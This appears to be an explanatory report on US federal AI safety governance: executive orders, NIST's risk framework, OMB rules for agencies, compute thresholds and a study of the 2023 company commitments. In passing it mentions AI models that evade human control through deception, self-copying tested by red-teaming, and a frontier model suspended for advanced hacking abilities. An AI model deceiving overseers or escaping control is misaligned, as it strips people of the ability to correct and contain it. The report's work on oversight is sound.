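# Federal Leadership in AI Safety and a National AI Governance Framework for the United States

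## What federal leadership in AI safety involves

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems fail or behave in unintended ways. In the United States, most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and to the few companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Federal leadership means that the national government takes the main responsibility for deciding what counts as safe enough and for making sure developers comply. A national framework is the set of federal rules, guidelines and institutions it would use to do this.

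By December 2026 the United States had parts of a national AI governance framework, most of them voluntary. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, described a federal approach built on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and existing agency powers. It also described a shift in focus from safety to security. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with safety in a broad sense, including whether AI systems act on human values. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, deals mainly with security, above all cyberattacks.

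### Six jobs for a national government

Setting standards means writing down what counts as good practice. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, such as in planning a cyberattack. The comment period ends on February 22, 2027.

Government scientists can also test models, even where no standard exists. In April 2026 the federal testing center, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

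Collecting incident reports lets officials learn from failures that companies might prefer to keep quiet. In the June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily share and fix software vulnerabilities. This is only a narrow example, because the clearinghouse collects flaws of this kind rather than reports of AI models going wrong.

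Stopping a dangerous model requires legal power over a company. The Trump administration used such power in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

Coordination matters because responsibility for AI is spread across many agencies. On October 4, 2026, the president created a task force to coordinate their work, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. (The federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.) The task force has 120 days to determine how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force began by commissioning a study of cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control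 over models.

The last job is to settle what the states may regulate. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump has signed orders meant to override or penalize state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome.

### The agencies

The Department of Commerce promotes American industry and trade. Its agency NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, including for AI. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, promising in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that innovators would "no longer be limited by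 these standards". Its official name is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST's page of that title, which follows the new federal vocabulary.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026, its director has also been responsible for deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works on antitrust and consumer protection, as the ABA Journal notes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, prepares the president's budget, coordinates the release of executive orders and tells other agencies how to buy and use AI.

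### Legal instruments and how long they last

Any agency can publish guidelines, but no one has to follow them unless a law, contract or order makes them binding. Guidelines are also easy to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016), written for an earlier change of president, explains that a new president can tell agency heads to withdraw such documents immediately, with few procedural requirements.

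A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to the government, and breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An executive order has the force of law, but it is an instruction to federal officials. It can reach companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president, and it cannot authorize spending that Congress has not funded. Any later president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces the history of a 1992 order that made federal contractors tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked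 the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Agency rules are harder to undo. Congress delegates the power to make them, and they bind companies directly. The agency must usually publish a proposal and take public comments, generally for 30 days or more, before issuing the rule. Repealing a rule requires the same steps, and an injured party can ask a court to review whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation for the change.

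Independent commissions used to offer further protection because the president could not dismiss their members merely for disagreeing. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed FTC commissioner, by overturning a 90-year-old precedent. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents may now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will, but that the Federal Reserve is treated differently. A president could probably also remove the members of a future AI commission at will, whatever terms of office Congress set in the law creating it.

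Congress must pass a statute, and a president cannot repeal one alone, but an administration can choose not to enforce it. Under President Obama, for example, the Justice Department declined to enforce federal marijuana law in states that had legalized the drug, and an administration could treat an AI statute similarly.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. A guideline or a company's promise does not override state law. Adkins and Pepper (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, where a statute or regulation contains explicit preemptive language, from implied preemption, where courts infer Congress's intent from the law's structure and purpose. To undo preemption, Congress or the agency has to change the underlying federal law, or a court has to read that law more narrowly.

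### Why laws count training computation

A law on frontier models must specify which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and US state laws and bills in Congress have often kept that figure. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

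Heim and Koessler defend training computation as a measure on practical grounds. Researchers have found scaling laws that link more training computation to lower error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, so a legal duty can begin before the model exists. Companies that rent out chips can confirm the amount without seeing trade secrets. Large amounts of computation are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

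Training computation is a poor measure of danger because it is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. There is also disagreement about what to count. Heim and Koessler would include only the main run, while the EU's text includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

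A larger gap is the computation a model does when it is used. A model that reasons at length, or generates many answers and keeps the best, gains ability without any more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a model that answers in a single pass needs 10^26 training operations to reach a given ability, while a model that does more computation when it runs needs only 10^24. The second model would fall a hundredfold below the American threshold. Neither Biden's order nor the EU's threshold counts this computation.

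*The Closing Window* (2026) reduces the matter to two conditions: advanced models must need large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. Developers could avoid the need for large clusters by spreading a training run over many small sites, and better algorithms could make models below the threshold dangerous.

Heim and Koessler's own recommendation withstands most of these objections because it uses the computation threshold only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the safeguards a model needs would depend on the test results. Trump's June 2026 order replaced computation with a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Such a test measures the danger more directly, at least for cyberattacks, but a developer cannot determine alone whether a model qualifies, and Davis Wright Tremaine's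 lawyers warn that officials could widen or narrow the scope of review without public notice.

### The case for federal leadership and the case for caution

The federal government is better placed than the states to address AI risks that cross state and national borders. A company in San Francisco can release a model that people in every state use the same day, and a criminal who uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio may live somewhere else. States can regulate what companies sell to their residents, but they have no intelligence services and little control over foreign models that anyone can download. The federal government also has limited control over these downloads, but it can test the models and issue warnings.

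Competition is another argument for federal rules, because a developer that holds a model back for three months of testing gives its rivals three months to gain ground. Every company might accept the delay if the others did, and a binding rule can make them all wait where separate promises may fail. The Congressional Research Service noted that the June 2026 scheme for voluntary government review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. National rules remove this pressure between American companies, but federal officials still face competition from China. Trump turned down a first version of the order over worries about stifling innovation. Less than two weeks later he signed another, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

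To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, an evaluator has to compare its answers with what weapons scientists and intelligence officers know. Much of that knowledge is classified, and state officials and private auditors normally cannot see it. Federal testers may not be the only option, since the government can clear outside experts, but it still controls who gets clearance.

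Skeptics reply that regulators know less than developers about most aspects of a model. The developer's engineers watch it throughout training, while officials see it late and often only with the company's cooperation. That is a good reason to distrust detailed federal instructions on how to build a model, but a weaker objection to disclosure and testing, which help regulators learn what developers already know.

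Rules may also favor large firms, which can absorb the cost of audits and compliance staff more easily than start-ups can. A computation threshold can exempt start-ups for a while, but Heim and Koessler note that smaller developers will cross a fixed threshold as chips and algorithms improve. Raising the threshold would keep them exempt, but more capable models would also go unexamined.

Early rules can also lock in mistakes. For example, lawmakers based the computation threshold on training, and developers then found that they could also improve models greatly by using more computation when running them. The risk is greater with a statute, which may stand for decades, than with an executive order, which a president can revoke in a day. Critics of federal law therefore worry about the same permanence that its supporters want. Congress can reduce the risk by letting an agency update the technical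 details, but this also gives each new administration more room to weaken them.

Finally, states can experiment. When nobody knows which rules work, different state laws produce evidence, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. Federal preemption cuts that experimentation short. Developers answer that they cannot sensibly build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators.

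These arguments support some of the six jobs better than others. Borders and secrecy are strong reasons for federal testing of weapons-related abilities and for a federal power to act in an emergency. They are much weaker reasons for Washington to displace state law on, say, chatbots for children, where the harm is local and the evidence is not secret.

### Five questions for every case

1. Who sets the rule? In the June 2026 review scheme the NSA's director decides which models count. Under the December 2026 pledges each company adopts its own internal standards.
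2. Who checks? Federal experts, an auditor whom the company hires and the company's own staff differ in what they can see and in whom they answer to.
3. Who can stop a model? Trump's June order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so an official who finds a danger during the review needs some other legal power to block a release.
4. What can the public see? Published test results let outsiders catch errors. A classified benchmark does not, even when secrecy has a good reason.
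5. Does it survive a change of president? The answer depends on the legal instrument, and also on who can fire the people in charge of enforcing it.

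## National guidelines: the NIST risk framework and the rules for federal agencies

Published guidelines can reduce risk even though nobody has to follow them. Some organizations cause harm because they do not know what a careful organization would check, and a good list of checks helps them. Outsiders can also use guidelines to judge a company's conduct. A customer can require them in a contract, and an injured person's lawyer can ask why a company ignored them. Guidelines do little to restrain a company that understands a danger and accepts it for commercial reasons, unless someone else makes ignoring them expensive.

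The main American guideline is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST intends it for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The framework describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, privacy and fairness, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. NIST warns that they are not a checklist, and organizations may choose the ones that suit them.

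### The four functions in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that scores patients arriving in its emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. The most dangerous error would be to give a low score to someone who is critically ill.

The govern function concerns the organization more than the model. The hospital adds the product to an inventory of its AI systems, names the executive accountable for the risk, and records whether the nurse's judgment or the model's output takes precedence. It also plans what staff will do if the vendor's system fails outside business hours and how it will eventually retire the model.

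To map the risk, the hospital records that the model will score only adults, which patients the training data came from, and what the model cannot judge. It estimates how often errors might happen and how much harm they would cause. It also sets its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. For example, it might allow the model to underrate at most 2 percent of critically ill patients. The hospital should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

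Measuring means testing the model in conditions like the hospital's own, with help from experts who did not build it. The hospital runs the model on the records of 1,000 past patients who were critically ill. The model scores 15 of them too low, an error rate of 1.5 percent, which is within the limit. But nine of those errors are among the 200 patients who spoke little English, an error rate of 4.5 percent. NIST also tells organizations to document the risks they cannot measure. At this hospital, one such risk might be that tired nurses start to trust the score too much.

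The hospital then has to manage the risks it found, which NIST says it can do by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them. A nurse could assess patients who speak little English without using the score, or the hospital could drop the model and improve its existing procedure. If it uses the model, it keeps monitoring the results, lets staff override the score, gives someone the authority to switch the model off, and tells affected people about errors.

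These steps would probably catch a problem that a hasty buyer would miss. But the hospital chose the 2 percent limit itself. A second hospital could set its limit at 5 percent, use the same model unchanged, and follow the framework just as faithfully. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

### Is the framework too general?

The main criticism of the framework is that it is too general to test against. An auditor can confirm that a hospital set a limit and ran its tests, but cannot conclude from the framework alone that the model is too dangerous.

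Because the NIST framework is general, the same document can serve a hospital, a bank and a power company. A 2 percent limit on missed emergencies, for example, would be irrelevant to a lender. Where a sector already has its own limits, NIST tells organizations to follow them. NIST also acknowledges that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, so any numerical limits it set in 2023 might have been wrong.

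That reply is fairly convincing for hospitals, because medical regulators and malpractice lawyers push them to accept less risk, but less so for frontier developers. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product and had no say in its release. A framework that lets the developer set its own risk tolerance leaves the most important decision to the party that gains most from a release.

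Because the framework is general, NIST also publishes profiles, which are versions of it for particular sectors or technologies. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency released a profile on July 26, 2024 for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the 12 risks the profile covers, including confabulation (false statements that a model presents as fact), breaches of privacy, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the hospital added a chatbot to summarize patients' records, for example, the chatbot might confabulate an allergy. The profile makes such risks harder to overlook, but like the framework, it is voluntary.

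### The revision and the work on agents

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. In the plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. At least one of the 19 categories would need rewriting because it deals with workforce diversity and inclusion. NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention tests for bias, so the hospital's check on patients who speak little English could remain. In June 2026 NIST's page still described the framework as under revision.

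Meanwhile NIST has worked on more specific guidance. It drafted a profile on cybersecurity and AI, with public comments due by January 30, 2026. In April it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff dated the arrival of agents to 2024–25 and noted that no consensus standards for them existed yet. Guidelines take less time to produce than statutes, but they still trail the technology by a year or two. Generative chatbots, for example, spread in late 2022, and NIST's profile came out about 20 months later.

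### How guidelines acquire force

Government purchasing is the most direct way to get companies to follow a guideline. A company that wants to sell to federal agencies has to accept their terms, and it may then find it easier to offer every customer the same product. Each administration can set terms for its own purposes. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, an order Trump issued alongside the Action Plan requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Another administration could require safety tests of its suppliers' models.

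OMB issued general purchasing rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-22. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI and recommends contract terms. Agencies should keep testing what they buy in real-world conditions, avoid dependence on a single vendor, stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission, and buy American AI where they can.

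The federal government has built tools for purchasing AI but has shown little evidence of better purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The report cites a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases.

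States can also give the framework legal weight. Colorado and Texas have written it into safe harbors, according to the online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it can show that it took certain steps. The Texas law, for example, can protect a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Safe harbors give companies a strong reason to follow guidelines, but they have the same main weakness as the framework, because a company with lax limits and complete records might qualify as easily as a cautious one.

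Courts can consider NIST's guidelines without a special statute. In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a federal guideline is evidence of what that requires. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects that NIST's cybersecurity profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If a patient died after the triage model gave a low score, the family's lawyer could ask why the hospital had skipped the tests that NIST recommends. An insurer could ask the same question before selling the hospital a policy.

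### The government's rules for itself

The government can also turn guidelines into orders for its own agencies. M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept many of its safeguards. It binds agencies but gives the public no new rights against them. It does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its risk rules.

The strictest requirements apply to what OMB calls high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. It is still high-impact if a human checks the decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, screening of job applicants and detection of benefit fraud.

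If a Veterans Affairs hospital used the triage model, the presumption would cover it. The department would have to test the model before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had not worked on the model would review the assessment, and the official accepting the risk would sign it. The department would then have to monitor the model, train the staff who use it, keep suitable human oversight, offer affected patients human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place or safely stop using the AI.

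Compliance with OMB's rules is much easier to check than compliance with NIST's framework, because an agency has either written an impact assessment or it has not. But OMB, like NIST, set no maximum error rate, and the official who signs the assessment decides how much risk is acceptable.

Agencies can also avoid the requirements in three ways. An official can determine in writing that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

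### What agencies did

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzed the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses. The agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) reported that 215 of those were at Veterans Affairs. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

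Agencies began publishing those inventories in January 2026, so the 85 percent figure mostly describes the months before the deadline. MeriTalk reported that the FBI, for example, had nine high-impact uses at that stage and had not completed an impact assessment for any of them.

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3 (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation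 had posted no updates. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

Other agencies complied by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two office assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot. That may well be right, since few officials would base a benefits decision on an office assistant. But agencies across the government reported 110 uses that they had ruled were not high-impact, even though OMB's list presumes they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies argued that the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision.

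Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would cover many more uses, some of them trivial, and agencies are already struggling with the paperwork for 445 uses.

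A dispute at the Small Business Administration shows how much the definition matters. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general believed the project was high-impact but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency had left the project out of its inventory, had not convened the AI governance board that OMB requires, and had not set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

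OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Even if an official makes the final choice, that official may never consider applicants the software ranks low.

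Full compliance would still leave some risks uncovered. GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. The Defense Department has its own rules and reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the department's office in charge of responsible AI faced problems with staffing and with coordination across the department.

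### Fewer harms or more paperwork?

None of these studies shows that the guidelines have reduced harm. Brookings checked whether agencies had reported their safeguards, and the inspector general checked whether an agency had set up the required processes. GAO also examined how 12 agencies use generative AI and the guidance on it, but it described their practices and difficulties and did not measure the effects on people. There is even less evidence that NIST's framework works, because in 2023 NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to "future NIST activities".

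The strongest sign that the rules had a practical effect is that Veterans Affairs and the Labor Department withdrew some tools around the deadline. But nobody has shown that those tools were hurting anyone or that the replacements work better. Researchers could look for evidence at Veterans Affairs, where high-impact tools help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. They could compare how many cancers doctors missed before and after the department added the required training and monitoring.

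## The 2023 company commitments and the Biden executive order

Joe Biden was the first president to try to manage the risks of frontier models. His administration first sought voluntary commitments from companies, which could make them immediately and without a vote in Congress. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight. Three months later, Biden signed an executive order that made one of these commitments, sharing safety information with the government, mandatory for developers of the largest models.

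### What the companies promised

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. Test their models by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Outside experts would help, and the tests would cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
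3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's outputs, so a thief who copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI produced a piece of audio or an image.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
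8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It is harder to check whether a company is "protecting children", which is part of the seventh commitment, because the White House never specified how much protection would be enough. The promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any on the market at the time of the announcement.

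PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some commitments called for outside oversight, but that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. A company that broke its commitments still took some legal risk. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that the FTC may have a deception case against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard.

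Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

### The reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It was almost 20,000 words long, and Chilson found only two longer orders in American history, both manuals for military trials. Its instructions covered workers' rights, housing, health care and many other subjects, but only a small part of the order placed duties directly on AI companies.

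To require reports from AI companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. The definition covered such models even if they had safeguards.

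Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering, and how their models performed in red-team tests. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

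Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the government would know about most places where someone could train a covered model quickly.

Biden's executive order did not require models to achieve any particular test result, and its reporting rule gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a release. If a company had reported that its model could help design a pathogen, officials would have needed some other law to stop the company from releasing it. The reports went to the government, not to the public.

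### The agencies' work and the AI Safety Institute

Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write a guide to the risks of generative AI and guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year.

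In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris went to Britain for an international summit on AI safety and announced a new US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. The following year the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. In October 2024 Biden made the institute the center of the government's testing of advanced models.

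According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024), agencies completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year on schedule. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* divided the order into 150 requirements and checked such claims against public evidence. The researchers could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House claimed as complete. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71 percent.

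The other 20 may have been finished, because some agencies published few details of their work. The Stanford researchers thought that the government had made swift progress and reported on it better than under earlier AI orders. But even at 180 days, outsiders could not verify almost three in ten of the requirements that the White House said were complete.

Agencies often completed an action required by the order by publishing a document. By Chilson's count, the order called for 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 pieces of guidance and 11 proposed regulations. A report on the dangers of AI to the power grid, for example, makes the grid safer only if someone acts on it.

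The Commerce Department had the reporting rule in force by January 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), and companies reported their test results, training plans and computing clusters. The government hired more than 250 AI specialists and wrote a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. It planned to require recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Such screening could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence even if an AI model had helped design it.

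### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by December 31, 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the promise to protect weights into whether a company stores them in a secure environment, whether it has a program for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, rather than leaks or news reports, showed that it met the criterion.

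Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. That is modest for yes-or-no questions, where random answers would match about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. The whole team discussed the disputed cases and settled on a final score for each.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent.

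The scores for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and labeling | 92% |
| Public reports | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing risk information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The watermarking score is misleadingly high because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to label and received full marks. The companies met only about 47 percent of the indicators for the other commitments.

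Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their summary but 22.9 percent in their results. Giving Palantir zero in one calculation and full marks in the other would produce exactly this gap. Weight protection ranks last either way, and the overall average changes by less than one percentage point.

The low score for red-teaming is probably more worrying than the overall average, because red-teaming is the commitment most likely to reveal a catastrophic risk before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every danger on the White House's list.

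### What public documents can miss

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, because a detailed description would help thieves. Companies also remove old web pages or put documents where researchers may not find them.

The indicator for sharing information with governments shows how large this problem could be. Wang and colleagues gave the point only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because of their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Yet two months before the cutoff, the White House had reported that developers of the most powerful systems were sending Commerce their test results under Biden's order. It did not name the developers, but if Google was among them, it scored zero on that indicator while sharing safety information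 with the government.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without revealing how hard the testers tried. "We don't actually know the results of their red teaming," one interviewee said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

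The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signatories did better because the commitments suited the way they already worked. A better test would compare each company's practices before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

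Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define compliance and that companies publish what they did to fulfill each promise, perhaps six months after making it. They also want promises that fit each company's business. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) acknowledged that companies' responsibilities depend on their roles, but all the companies signed much the same list, so some that hardly developed models promised to protect model weights.

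### The revocation and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. Later that month, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

The reporting duty lost its basis. In September 2024, Commerce had begun to turn it into a regulation, which would have been harder to remove once finished. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required quarterly reports. But at the end of October, less than three months before Trump took office, the White House still described the regulation as a proposal.

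The company commitments survived, at least on paper, because they had never depended on the order. NIST's generative AI profile, which the agency had finished on its 270-day deadline, also survived, as did many of OMB's safeguards for federal agencies. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and state laws and bills in Congress reused the 10^26 threshold. The main duty on private companies ended, and most of what lasted was advice, promises or rules for the government itself.

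### Did the order fail because it lacked a statute?

The best evidence for this view is that Trump revoked the reporting rule on his first day in office, which he could not have done if Congress had written the same duty into law. The Biden administration acknowledged in July 2023 that managing the risks of AI would "require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

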